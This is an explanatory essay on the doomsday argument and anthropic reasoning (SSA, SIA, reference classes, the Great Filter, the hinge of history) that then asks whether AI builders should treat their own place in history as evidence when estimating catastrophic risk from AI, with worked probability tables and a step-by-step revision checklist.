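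The doomsday argument treats people like the balls. A person's birth rank is her place in the order in which all humans are born, and for someone alive in 2000 it was roughly 60 billion. The physicist Brandon Carter thought of the argument first but didn't publish it, and the philosopher John Leslie published it in 1989. Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, explains their version with Bayes' theorem.

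It rests on the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which is to reason as if you were a random member of all the observers who actually exist in your reference class. Here the reference class is all humans, past, present and future. If N people ever live, each birth rank up to N has a probability of 1/N, so for a person of rank r:

P(N given r) ∝ P(N) × 1/N, for N ≥ r

Suppose the human race will total either 200 billion or 200 trillion people, and someone gives the smaller total a prior probability of 5%. Her birth rank is a thousand times more probable if the smaller total is right, so her probability for that total rises from 5% to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95/1,000), or about 98%.

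The smaller total still leaves 140 billion births to come, which would take about a thousand years at the present birth rate. But the argument also raises the probability of an earlier end. Suppose the priors are 1% for extinction this century, after a total of 70 billion births, 4% for a total of 200 billion and 95% for 200 trillion. The argument then raises the chance of extinction this century to 41%. Most of that shift comes from the high prior on a vast future. If the priors were instead 1% for extinction this century and 99% for a total of 200 billion births, the 1% would rise only to about 3%.

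Gott's version, which applies his rule for durations to births, doesn't require an explicit prior. He concluded that humanity has only about a one in a billion chance of colonising the galaxy, because colonisation would lead to at least a billion times as many people as have lived so far. Bostrom considers the lack of an explicit prior a crucial flaw, since we know a good deal about humanity's prospects and a forecast should use that knowledge. Gott's and Leslie's versions agree if the prior is proportional to 1/N, as in the derivation Gott later endorsed. Leslie's version allows any prior, so someone who starts out extremely confident of a long future can remain fairly confident. Leslie also thought people could improve their chances, and hoped the argument would persuade them to try.

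### Treating existence as evidence

Someone who reasons by SSA alone takes her own existence for granted. The self-indication assumption (SIA) is to treat your existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. A larger population offers more chances to be one of its members, so she first multiplies the prior for each total by N:

P(N given that I exist) ∝ N × P(N)

She then takes her birth rank into account in the same way as before:

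P(N given r) ∝ (1/N) × N × P(N) = P(N), for N ≥ r

The N cancels the 1/N. Her birth rank rules out totals smaller than r and otherwise leaves her prior unchanged.

| | 200 billion people | 200 trillion people |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 5% | 95% |
| After the birth rank, with SSA alone | 98% | 2% |
| After SIA, before the birth rank | 0.005% | 99.995% |
| After SIA and the birth rank | 5% | 95% |

Kopf, Krtouš and Page showed the exact cancellation in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (1994). The factor N resembles Caves's correction for long-lived things in Gott's rule. The two cases differ, though, because a visitor could arrive and find no Berlin Wall, but nobody could observe their own nonexistence.

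This cancellation is so convenient that it needs an independent justification, and Olum offers one with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You know all this, and then you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. With SSA alone, you should give heads a probability of 50% before learning your room number and 99% afterwards. With SIA as well, you should give heads 1% before and 50% afterwards.

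Olum compares this with two experiments on volunteers. In the first, the experimenter picks ten or a thousand people at random from a large pool. Being picked is then evidence for tails, and the answer of 50% is right. In the second, she has promised you a place whatever the coin does, and 99% is right. Olum thinks creation is like the first experiment, because everyone in the rooms can reason in the same way. The experimenter can promise only ten of the thousand people a place under both outcomes, so anyone who relies on such a promise must think that they would have existed whatever the coin did, while most of the others would not. The weakness of this comparison is that people are not picked from an existing pool before they are born.

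He also points out an odd jump in SSA's probabilities. Suppose tails produces ten billion people and heads produces some smaller number. Before anyone looks at a room number, the probability of heads under SSA is one half whether heads produces a billion people or one, but zero if heads produces none. Under SIA, the probability falls smoothly towards zero as that number shrinks.

In another of his objections, a star has a 90% chance of exploding, and an explosion would damage the Earth without killing everyone. People firmly resolve to colonise space if it explodes, which would multiply the number of humans who ever live by a thousand. Under SSA without SIA, the chance of an explosion then falls from 90% to below 1%, because an explosion would make our early birth ranks very surprising. The resolution has the same effect even if the star has already exploded and the light hasn't reached us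 yet. Thomas's reply to the anthropic shadow assumed that ordinary chances hold even for events that change how many people exist, and SSA without SIA is incompatible with that assumption.

Ćirković defends SSA against this charge in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*. He argues that an influence on the past is paradoxical only if someone could use it to prevent its own cause, and he sees no way to do that here. He adds that the 90% reflects our ignorance about the star, so it can change with our evidence. This shows that the result is not contradictory, but it is still hard to believe that passing a resolution could protect people from a star.

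### The Presumptuous Philosopher

SIA has an equally strange consequence. If two theories of the cosmos fit the ordinary evidence equally well, but one implies ten trillion intelligent species and the other implies ten, a philosopher who accepts SIA would consider the first a trillion times more likely without any further evidence. If an experiment then contradicted the first theory, she would conclude that the physicists had made a mistake or committed fraud, since either is far more probable than one in a trillion. Bostrom calls this case the Presumptuous Philosopher and rejects SIA because of it.

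Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, replies that the case combines two different comparisons. If the two theories agree on the size of the universe but differ in how densely intelligent species occur, he thinks SIA gives the right answer. If the theories differ in the size of the universe, he thinks no clear conclusion is possible, so the case is not a reason to reject SIA.

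Neal also draws support from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters toss a fair coin and put a woman to sleep. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she doesn't remember the first waking. If they repeated the experiment many times, only a third of her wakings would follow heads, which suggests that she should give heads a probability of one third each time she wakes. SIA gives the same answer, while SSA without SIA gives one half. Neal considers the arguments for one third conclusive, though some philosophers defend one half.

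Ćirković regards SIA as an ad hoc way to escape the doomsday argument. One of his objections is that SIA favours a universe without a cosmic horizon if only observers within our horizon count, but astronomers have had good evidence since 1998 that our universe has one. This objection is weak because a supporter of SIA can also count observers beyond the horizon.

*The Noonday Argument* (Lacki, 2021) finds a similar problem in the doomsday argument. A civilisation that filled the galaxy might have 10²⁰ members at a time. Someone who trusted SSA would be so sure that no such civilisation exists that, if astronomers found one, she would have to suspect a worldwide conspiracy to fake the data. Lacki doesn't accept SIA either, because it implies that we should start out thinking a galactic future is 10²⁰ times more likely than extinction by 2100, then return to even odds when we learn what year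 it is, and nobody reasons this way.

### A doomsday argument that uses SIA

SIA cancels the argument from birth rank, but in 2010 Katja Grace used SIA to reach a gloomy conclusion in another way. She started from the Great Filter, which is whatever stops nearly all planets from producing a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. We see no such civilisations, so something must be preventing them. The obstacle could lie behind us, for example if life rarely begins, or ahead of us, for example if civilisations usually destroy themselves.

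Suppose a million planets could support life. If the filter is early, one of them reaches our stage and goes on to colonise space. If it is late, all million reach our stage and only one survives. The sky looks much the same either way, but a late filter implies a million times as many civilisations like ours. By SIA, a late filter is a million times more likely than it seemed before, and our own chance of survival is very small. The title of Grace's original post, *SIA doomsday: the filter is ahead*, refers to this conclusion.

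In *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*, Grace explains why the factors no longer cancel. In the ordinary argument, we know how many people share our situation but not how many others there will be. SSA contributes a factor of 1/total and SIA a factor of total, so the product is 1. For the filter, we are uncertain how many people share our situation. If all but one observer share it, SSA contributes (total − 1)/total and SIA again contributes total, so the product is total − 1, and both assumptions favour the larger population.

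Grace's argument has other weak points. *SIA won't doom you*, whose author had earlier endorsed the argument, objects that arguments about the filter depend on time, and that we know roughly how old the galaxy is. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* argues that if the few surviving civilisations run enormous numbers of simulations of people like us, SIA favours the hypothesis that we live in one of them, and such simulations require survivors to run them. *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* also found that SIA does not imply doom once the model includes simulations.

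The argument also gives evidence only for dangers that would leave space empty. An AI that killed its makers and then spread through space would not explain why we see no one there. The discussion of *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, Grace's summary of her thesis, therefore concludes that AI becomes less of a concern relative to other risks.

Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, offers a different argument meant to survive SIA. He represents each civilisation as an urn of numbered balls, pours the balls from many urns into one, and draws a single ball. A low number suggests that the urns were small on average, however many balls there are in total. He estimates humanity's risk of global catastrophe at about 0.2% a year, or 18% over a century. However, he assumes that the total number of observers doesn't depend on how long civilisations last, so a universe with longer-lived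 civilisations has fewer civilisations. If the number of civilisations is fixed instead, SIA cancels the effect again.

### Whom to count

The argument from birth rank also depends on the reference class. In Olum's variant of God's Coin Toss, heads produces ten humans, and tails produces the same ten plus 990 chimpanzees. If you are human and chimpanzees belong to your reference class, SSA gives heads a probability of 99%. If they don't belong, perhaps because they can't follow the argument, the probability is 50%. Bostrom also accepts that extraterrestrials could matter. If many other civilisations exist, some short-lived and some long-lived, and the class includes their members, most observers live in the long-lived ones and the doomsday conclusion no longer follows.

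This dependence disappears under SIA. Let C be the number of observers in the class and D the number who have exactly your evidence. SSA weights each hypothesis by D/C. SIA multiplies that by C, which leaves D. Neal shows that the result is the same for any class wide enough to include everyone with your evidence. He considers the doomsday argument absurd mainly because, without SIA, the answer depends on a choice of class that has nothing to do with facts about the world.

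One attempt to make the choice less arbitrary is to count observer-moments, short stretches of a person's experience, instead of whole people. Someone who lives for 80 years then counts twice as much as someone who lives for 40. Ćirković says this doesn't change the essential conclusion. Counting observer-moments would even strengthen the conclusion if people in the distant future lived for centuries, because a long future would then contain still more of them.

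In *A Meta-Doomsday Argument*, Turchin shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of reference class. By Gott's rule, a class has a 95% chance of ending before it reaches 20 times its present age or size.

| Reference class | Age or size so far | Turchin's 95% limit on the time left |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, by age | 200,000 years | 4 million years |
| Human civilisation, by age | 5,000 years | 100,000 years |
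| All humans, by births | 60 billion people | 9,100 years |
| People able to understand the argument, by age | 200 years | 4,000 years |
| People able to understand the argument, by number | 1 million people | 1,000 years |
| People who know the argument, by number | 10,000 people | 360 years |

Turchin thinks the natural reference class is people who know the argument, because only they can be surprised by their early position. Counting from 1993, when Gott published, this class was 25 years old in 2018 and had an even chance of ending by 2043. At the end of 2026, the same calculation gives about 2060. As Turchin says, this predicts the end of the class, not of the world. The class could end because someone publishes a convincing refutation or because people lose interest.

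Gwern's parody *The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument* (2025) applies Gott's rule to mentions of the doomsday argument on the forum LessWrong. The site had 44 mentions in its first 16 years, so the median forecast was 44 more over the next 16 years, ending in 2041. Gwern noted that this was close to Turchin's 2043 and credited the match to "divine benevolence". The dates are close because both reference classes began within living memory, and Gott's rule predicts a short future for any young class.

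Simpson thinks that having several reference classes is harmless if nobody picks them with hindsight. He compares birth rank to latitude. A man born in Scotland who knows only how many people were born south of him can estimate how many were born north of him, whether he counts Scots, Europeans or everyone. But he would go wrong if he started counting at a landmark just to his south, such as the Mediterranean, and concluded that few people live to the north. Similarly, the small number of people born since the invention of nuclear weapons is no evidence of an imminent apocalypse. The analogy is a good reason to distrust the class of people who know the doomsday argument, since that class begins at a recent landmark. It doesn't settle which of the wider classes to use for a forecast about humanity.

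Turchin estimates how likely it is that any version of the doomsday argument is valid, and calls this the meta-doomsday argument. He lists eight researchers who support the argument and 11 who oppose it, which gives a 42% chance that it is right. Weighting them by how often other researchers cite their work raises this to 74%, but he divides the opponents' total by 20 instead of 11. Correcting that gives 62%. He also counts Bostrom as a supporter, although Bostrom thinks the argument ultimately fails. In any case, a tally of people who chose to write about the question is weak evidence.

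### Was anyone sampled?

Many people object that they could not have been born at another time. One commenter on the forum post *The Meta-Anthropic Argument* says the argument makes sense only if souls exist first and then enter bodies at random. Without souls, the commenter argues, each person's birth rank is fixed, and there is no coincidence to explain.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, reply that sampling is only a way of describing ignorance. A game show contestant can give each of three doors a probability of one third without believing that anyone chose the door at random. They imagine a professor who writes a program to draw conclusions from its user's memories. The professor can't predict which of the universe's N observers will use the program. This removes the need for souls, but it doesn't show that a user who already knows her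 place in history should reason as the professor would.

Another reply is that if everyone who ever lives said "I am among the last 95% of humans", 95% of them would be right. That is correct as an average over all humans, but it need not be the probability for someone who knows her approximate birth rank, as each of us does. Caves found the same problem with his dogs of known age.

The post itself argues that our being early in history is unsurprising once we know the date. People wonder about their place in history soon after they discover science, and later generations will have better ways to learn humanity's fate. Nearly everyone who asks the question will therefore be early, however long humanity lasts. This defeats the doomsday argument if the reference class is people who ask. If the class is all humans, the askers are a smaller share of a larger population, so the factor 1/N applies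 again.

Bostrom answers the related objection that a person's birth rank is never new information to her. Someone who has drawn ball number 7 can't keep the odds between the two urns at fifty-fifty because she already knows the number. She should consider what she would have expected before she knew it. Bostrom warns that this is only an aid to thinking, and that the human case differs from the urns because no one could ever have wondered which human she would be.

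In Lacki's parable, a teacher accepts that we should not expect to live at a special time, and reasons that the exact middle of history would be special. Since 109 billion people have been born, he is 95% sure that the number still to be born is not between 98 and 119 billion. That number could be in the trillions or zero. His reasoning is as valid as Gott's, because both exclude a twentieth of the possible positions in history, and there is no reason to exclude the ends, as Gott does, rather than the middle.

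The Bayesian version avoids this flaw because it relies on the factor 1/N, where N is the number of observers. But that factor counts against every hypothesis with many observers, including the hypotheses that distant aliens exist and that the universe is infinite. Taken to its limit, it favours solipsism, the belief that you are the only conscious being.

Lacki instead proposes describing each theory in fine physical detail, without words like "I" and "now", and testing it only by the facts it predicts. If an alien drew one human at random from all of history and got number 60 billion, the alien would have good evidence for a short history, because the draw could have come out differently. We made no such draw. A short history and a long one both include a person with our birth rank who sees what we see, so that person's existence can't favour either theory.

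### Where specialists still disagree

Carter, Leslie and Gott accept the argument. They answered the first draft of *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* at length, and neither side persuaded the other. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that nobody had refuted the argument, although he expected it to fail.

Opponents disagree about what should replace SSA. Dropping it is difficult because, in a big enough universe, observers somewhere make every possible mistaken measurement. A scientist needs a reason to think her own measurements are not among them, and SSA provides one. Neal prefers to use only the fact that someone with exactly your memories exists, which usually gives the same results as SSA and SIA together. Brewer and colleagues object that this still inflates the estimated population of the universe. They restore a sampling step like SSA's, which brings back a factor that shrinks as the population grows.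 They say the choice of reference class doesn't affect substantive conclusions if the class is large enough, but they leave the full theory of reference classes to later work.

The objections seem stronger than the argument, especially its dependence on the reference class and the example in which a resolution can make a star safe. But the argument still matters to someone who is 90% confident that it is wrong. In the example with three possible futures, SSA alone raised the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 41%. Someone who gave SSA alone a 10% chance of being the right method, and weighted the two estimates accordingly, would put the risk at 5%.

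## Should builders treat their own place in history as evidence?

The doomsday argument counts all humans, but a builder could apply the same reasoning to her own profession. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), she would treat herself as a random draw from everyone who will ever build frontier systems. Her place among them would be surprisingly early if the era lasted for decades and employed many more builders, but ordinary if it ended soon. On that assumption, she should expect a short era, and if she also thinks short eras tend to end badly, she should raise her estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

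Nobody seems to have published this argument about builders' own risk estimates. It applies the doomsday argument to a narrower reference class. The nearest precedent is Turchin's *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* (2021), which considers people who follow AI research and know about arguments of this type. Their number doubles every five to ten years, so most of them live near the end of AI research. Turchin infers that this end will come around 2030, through the creation of AI or some other global catastrophe. He calls this speculation, and a related calculation gave 2025. He forecasts only when AI will arrive, so his result doesn't give builders an estimate of how dangerous it will be.

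### Two worked cases

Suppose a short era employs 2 units of builders in total and a long era employs 20, where a unit is any fixed number of people. The priors in this table are invented.

| Future | Prior | Builders in total | Prior ÷ builders | After SSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short era, ends in catastrophe | 10% | 2 | 0.05 | 18% |
| Short era, ends harmlessly | 40% | 2 | 0.20 | 73% |
| Long era, safe | 50% | 20 | 0.025 | 9% |

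The self-sampling assumption (SSA) raises the estimated risk of catastrophe from 10% to 18%. The self-indication assumption (SIA) cancels this increase, as it does in the doomsday argument, and leaves the estimate at 10%.

Even SSA alone couldn't have raised the risk above 20% here, however many builders the long era had. A short era has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and SSA changes only the relative probability of short and long eras.

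The same reasoning can also lower the estimated risk. Suppose short and long eras are equally likely, with a 20% chance of catastrophe in a short era and 30% in a long one, perhaps because a long era produces more powerful systems. The prior risk is 25%. If SSA then makes the short era ten times as likely as the long one, the risk falls to 21%. A builder can't tell whether her place in history should raise or lower her estimate until she has judged how likely catastrophe is in eras of different lengths.

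In the combined forecast with the first set of weights, early endings are more dangerous than late ones because more of them are handovers. The next table uses a 30% risk of catastrophe for every handover and adds the small allowance for direct catastrophes. It sets the number of builders so far to 1, doubles the total every two years until 2036, and uses a total of 50 if the era lasts longer.

| When the era ends | Forecast | Risk of catastrophe in that case | Builders in total | After SSA |
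|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2028 | 25% | 23% | 1.4 | 64% |
| 2029–2031 | 28% | 12% | 3.4 | 29% |
| 2032–2036 | 19% | 12% | 13 | 5% |
| Later | 28% | 12% (assumed) | 50 | 2% |

Accepting the builders' argument raises the estimated overall risk of catastrophe from 15% to 19%, and the estimated chance that the era ends by 2028 from 25% to 64%. Someone who accepts it should therefore mainly change her forecast of how long the era lasts, and change her estimate of catastrophe only slightly.

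### Who counts as a builder

The reference class matters here even more than in the original doomsday argument, because "builder" has no natural boundary. An engineer who designs chips might count, and so might someone who wrote theorem-proving programs in 1960. A plateau also complicates the class, because companies would keep building the best systems they could, and their later employees would also be builders of frontier systems. The next table applies SSA to the three futures from the first example, using four reference classes.

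| Who counts | Total if short and catastrophic | Total if short and harmless | Total if long and safe | Risk of catastrophe after SSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builders during the era | 2 | 2 | 20 | 18% |
| The same, plus 8 units of earlier AI researchers | 10 | 10 | 28 | 15% |
| Builders during the era and after a plateau | 2 | 20 | 20 | 53% |
| All humans (separate scale) | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 99% |

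The builder has the same evidence in all four rows, but her answer ranges from 15% to 99% depending only on whom she counts as a colleague. SIA gives 10% in every row.

The argument also assumes that a builder is a random member of the class she chooses, and she probably isn't. *The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument* makes this point jokingly when it rules out any follow-up calculation that a reader makes in response to the post, because the post determined when the reader made it. A builder who asks the question in late 2026 is probably prompted by Coxon's resignation or METR's report, and such events are more likely at some points in an era than at others.

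A builder also knows much more about herself than her occupation. *The Meta-Anthropic Argument* suggests that doomsday arguments give odd results because people leave most of what they know out of the calculation. If an omitted fact makes them unusual, assuming they are typical misleads them. A builder knows the date, her employer's plans and how the latest models perform. These facts bear directly on how long the era will last, and she would have to ignore them to treat herself as a random draw.

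### If AI agents count

AI agents already write code and run experiments at frontier companies, so they may belong in the reference class of builders too. Suppose human builders total 2 units in each of three possible futures: a plateau (50% likely), a safe handover (40%) and a catastrophic handover (10%). After either kind of handover, AI agents equal to 2,000 units continue the work.

Even with the same assumptions about how dangerous AI is, the estimated risk of catastrophe depends on who counts as a builder and whether building continues after a catastrophic handover. If only humans count, the three futures contain equally many builders and the risk stays at 10%. If agents count too, SSA makes any handover look very improbable, because a human would be so unusual among the builders in that future, and the risk of catastrophe falls to about 0.02%. But if a catastrophic handover stopped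 all further building, that future would again contain only 2 units, and the risk would rise to 17%.

Agents are hard to count because a company may run thousands of copies of one model for an hour each, and a builder could count the model once, every copy, or the hours of work. Human builders may not remain a clear class either. Neal observes that if our descendants implant computers in their brains before they colonise the galaxy, they might no longer belong to our class, and the doomsday argument would then not make colonisation less likely.

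In *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, Pereira (2017) weights each mind by how much conscious experience it has instead of counting all minds equally. This explains why we find ourselves human although other animals greatly outnumber us. Superintelligent AIs, if conscious, would have far more experience than people and would probably be numerous, so a typical moment of experience would belong to one of them. Because our own experience is human, Pereira concludes that we will probably never create such AIs.

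Pereira's argument should comfort a builder who fears superintelligence, while the argument from her place among human builders may alarm her. Both assume that she is typical. Pereira's has a further weakness, because it gives no weight to AIs without consciousness and so provides no evidence about whether companies will build them.

An AI could also apply the doomsday argument to itself. The forum post *will an agi asi adopt the doomsday argument* points out that if the number of AIs keeps growing exponentially, a present-day system would be exceptionally early among them. Under SSA, it would therefore expect few successors. But it would first have to choose a reference class, and it would have no better basis for that choice than a human has.

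### The argument from importance

A builder may find her influence more striking than her date in history. If frontier AI decides humanity's future, she has more influence over that future than almost anyone who will ever live. *Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen, 2019) treats this kind of influence as evidence that humanity will end early, though it discusses everyone alive today rather than builders.

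He starts from what he calls the Hinge of History Hypothesis, after a phrase by the philosopher Derek Parfit. On this hypothesis, the risk of extinction is unusually high now, and a much longer period will follow in which people are either extinct or very safe. He measures a person's importance by the largest expected difference, for better or worse, that any action open to her would make to the total value of history. She doesn't have to take the action or succeed at it.

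Suppose that 100 billion people will ever live if humanity dies out soon and 100 trillion if it survives, and that in either case 10 billion of them live during the dangerous period. Those 10 billion are 10% of everyone in the short future but 0.01% in the long one. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), a person who learns that she is among them should multiply her odds of the short future by 1,000, which raises a 5% prior probability of that future to 98%.

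The doomsday argument from birth rank uses these same numbers, but SIA cancels that argument. Mogensen argues that SIA can't cancel the argument from importance. The table applies his reasoning to someone who accepts both SSA and SIA.

| Step | Odds, short future to long future |
|---|---|
| Prior | 5 : 95 |
| SIA favours the future with 1,000 times as many people | 5 : 95,000 |
| SSA, given the fact "I am here now" | 5 : 95 |
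| SSA, given her birth rank | 5 : 95 |
| SSA, given her importance | 5 : 0.095 |

Exactly one person occupies her place and time in either future, but a random person is a thousand times less likely to be that person if the future is long. Learning "I am here now" therefore cancels the whole effect of SIA. It also implies that she was born before anyone who exists only in the long future, so her birth rank adds nothing. She can't infer from it whether she is important, and Mogensen concludes that her importance is new evidence.

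The last step appears to be a mistake, even on Mogensen's own numbers. Once she knows she was born before anyone who exists only in the long future, she knows she is one of the first 100 billion people. Ten billion of those are unusually important, so her chance of being important is 10% whether the future is short or long. Learning she is important then leaves the odds at 5 to 95. Her importance would be new evidence for a short future only if importance were more common among the first 100 billion people in the short future than in the long one, and Mogensen assumes it isn't. Someone who accepts SIA can therefore reject this argument along with the original one. Someone who accepts SSA alone gets the 98%, but she can't combine it with the shift from birth rank, because that would count the same evidence twice.

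Mogensen also looks for ways to accept the reasoning but avoid the conclusion. It doesn't help to suppose that the danger never passes, because a steady 15% risk of extinction per century makes extinction within 450 years more likely than not. Nor does it help to suppose that danger returns when the stars burn out, because far fewer future lives would be at stake by then and our own time would still be unusually important. He leans towards a third option, which is to doubt that anyone alive today can affect the outcome, even if we can see the danger coming.

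An individual builder could believe she has little influence, since her company would replace her if she left. That is harder to believe about builders as a group, who have already stopped training runs when they thought it necessary. How much influence they have is a factual question about companies and governments, and they can't settle it by arguing that their influence would be a strange coincidence and that effort is therefore useless.

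### Is it suspicious to live at a turning point?

The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill draws a different conclusion from the same coincidence. In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, he argues that if humanity has a long future, the prior probability that ours is the most influential time is tiny, and the evidence for our special importance is too weak to overcome this. People have also been getting better at understanding how to shape the future, so later generations may have more influence than we do.

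MacAskill and Mogensen both find it hard to believe both that humanity has a long future and that the present is decisive. MacAskill rejects the claim that the present is decisive, while Mogensen's argument, taken to its conclusion, leads to rejecting the long future. A builder who wants to adjust her own risk estimate for this unlikely combination has to choose between them, because MacAskill's conclusion would lower the estimate and Mogensen's would raise it.

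Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, answers such doubts in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021). If people spread through the galaxy and last for a billion years, everyone alive today belongs to the first hundredth of a percent of that history, even if the expansion takes 100,000 years to start. The alternative is that something will prevent expansion for good, which is also a remarkable claim. Karnofsky is right that no view makes our position ordinary, but this does little to show that the turning point falls in the present decade, because his argument holds even if expansion is 100,000 years away.

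In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, the essayist Freddie deBoer asks what the odds are that we live in the most important period of human existence. In the passage that *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* quotes, he assumes that humans will last 300,000 years in all, so a 100-year life is a very small part of that time. He suspects that people who expect a transformation in their own lifetimes, including Sam Altman and Scott Alexander, want to believe that their times matter because they want to matter themselves.

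Alexander replies that important events aren't spread evenly over time. He estimates that 7% of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. Technological change is even more concentrated. World output has tripled since deBoer was born, so two thirds of its absolute growth, or about 20% of its proportional growth, happened in his lifetime. Alexander guesses from figures like these that there is a 15% chance the most important advance so far came within deBoer's life. Changes as large as the agricultural and industrial revolutions have happened twice, so he doubles this to a prior of about 30% for another one in a lifetime.

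He is much less sure about the end of the world. The 7% measures how surprised a person should be to belong to the last generation if the end comes. It doesn't measure the chance that the end will come, because trillions of people may still be born. He tentatively guesses 7% for that chance too, but admits he doesn't know how to calculate it.

Alexander's argument is stronger. DeBoer assumes that humanity will last another 50,000 years, which is part of the dispute. Alexander's priors are loose, since the choice between absolute and proportional growth changes them by a factor of three, but on any of his measures they are hundreds of times higher than deBoer's calendar implies. He also argues that observation should quickly override such priors. The prior chance of being born in Los Angeles is about 0.05%, but a baby who could see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should be nearly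 certain that she was born there. Builders are similarly well placed to observe what is happening in AI. DeBoer's warning about motives still holds, because a builder has more reason than most people to enjoy thinking her work is decisive.

### What builders know and who they are

Builders may still have good reason to disagree with outsiders about the risk. Some people at Anthropic have seen the evidence that the company removed from METR's report, and they can test new models months before the public can. This is ordinary evidence about AI. A builder can check whether her own reason is of this kind by imagining that she tells an outsider everything she knows. Her reason is about AI if the outsider should then change his estimate as much as she did, and about her place in history if it applies only to her because she is the one who lives now and does this job.

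Unpublished results can greatly change a builder's estimate of catastrophe. Suppose she gives a handover by 2028 a 16% chance, then sees an internal result that is three times as likely if that handover is coming as if it isn't. The chance rises to 36%. If a handover carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, its contribution to her total risk estimate rises from 5% to 11%. Unpublished results can also be reassuring, for example if a new method of supervising AI agents works better than expected.

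Her colleagues' opinions are harder to use, because people don't join or leave companies at random. In the following invented example, a company that stresses safety attracts worried researchers, half of the most worried ones later quit, and nobody changes their mind.

| Researcher's estimate of the risk | In the whole field | Join the company | Remain after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 people | 50 | 50 |
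| 10% | 300 people | 90 | 90 |
| 40% | 200 people | 40 | 20 |
| **Average estimate** | **12%** | **14%** | **11%** |

Surveys of the staff before and after the departures could seem more reassuring than they are, because any change may only reflect who left. Staff opinion could be biased in either direction, since salaries and shares give even a worried recruit a reason to believe that the work is safe. Colleagues also read the same internal documents, so a worry shared by twenty of them may count as only one piece of evidence.

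The builder went through the same selection. She can partly correct for it by recalling what she believed before she joined and listing what has changed her mind since. If the list consists of results, an outsider could check her reasoning. If her estimate drifted towards her colleagues' average and no particular result explains the change, she should move it some of the way back.

### Evidence already allowed for

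Even good evidence should change an estimate only once. Many people become more worried about AI after each impressive new model, including people who had expected the model to be that good. In an essay on predictable updating, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that those who had expected it should already have been that worried.

A person's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. In Carlsmith's example, someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be frighteningly capable. She would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. If her gut estimate is 10% because GPT-6 still seems far away, she is ignoring something she already expects to learn.

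Carlsmith made this mistake himself. In 2021 he estimated a 5% risk of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then. These estimates implied that he would be 92% confident of survival if such systems existed. When he realised he would be much more frightened than that, he more than doubled his estimate of the risk.

Suppose that in early 2025 a builder gave a 40% chance that AI would double the pace of research at her company by the end of 2026. She put the risk of catastrophe at 21% if it did and 6% if it didn't, which made her overall estimate 12%. If METR's report convinces her that the pace has doubled, she should raise her estimate to 21%. Being at work in such a dramatic year is not evidence beyond the events themselves, because she knew in 2025 that 2026 would come and that she would probably still be building AI.

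It can still be reasonable to expect one's worry to grow. Carlsmith describes a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. One waterfall in ten is deadly, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign halfway along. Most likely there will be no sign, and the risk will then rise to 10%. The rise is predictable but small, and a 20% chance of the risk dropping to zero balances it. Similarly, a builder who sees a 28% chance of a handover, and a 30% risk of catastrophe if it happens, should expect her estimate of catastrophe to rise from about 8% to 30% if a handover becomes certain. If it rises to 60% instead, either she has learned something new about how hard AI is to control or the 30% was too low.

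The chance that an estimate will ever grow x-fold can't be more than 1 in x, so someone whose estimate is 10% should give at most a 20% chance that evidence will ever raise it to 50%. Carlsmith warns against using such rules to defend an old number. A person who made a careless estimate should admit the error and correct it, without demanding evidence as strong as the old figure would require.

### How to decide whether to revise

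A builder who wonders whether to change her estimate could work through these steps in order.

1. Write down the event and the period, and split the estimate into parts. For example, a 28% chance of a handover by 2036 and a 30% risk of catastrophe if it happens give 8%.
2. List what she has learned since she last made the estimate, and cross out whatever she had already assumed, such as the date or a new model that performed as expected.
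3. Ask of each remaining item whether an outsider with the same information should react in the same way. If so, update the part of the estimate that it concerns. Results that are twice as likely if a handover is coming would raise the 28% to 44%, and the total to 13%.
4. Treat colleagues who rely on the same results as one source, and allow for who joined the company and who left. If their opinions rest on the results from the previous step, they add nothing.
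5. Consider her place in history only after that. She should choose the reference class before she does the calculation, and say how much she trusts SSA without SIA. If SSA alone would turn 13% into 17%, and she gives it a 10% chance of being the right method, her estimate rises by less than half a percentage point.
6. Compare the new figure with the old one. An estimate of 8% allowed at most about a 64% chance of ever reaching 13%. If she had thought such a rise nearly certain, the 8% was too low when she wrote it down.
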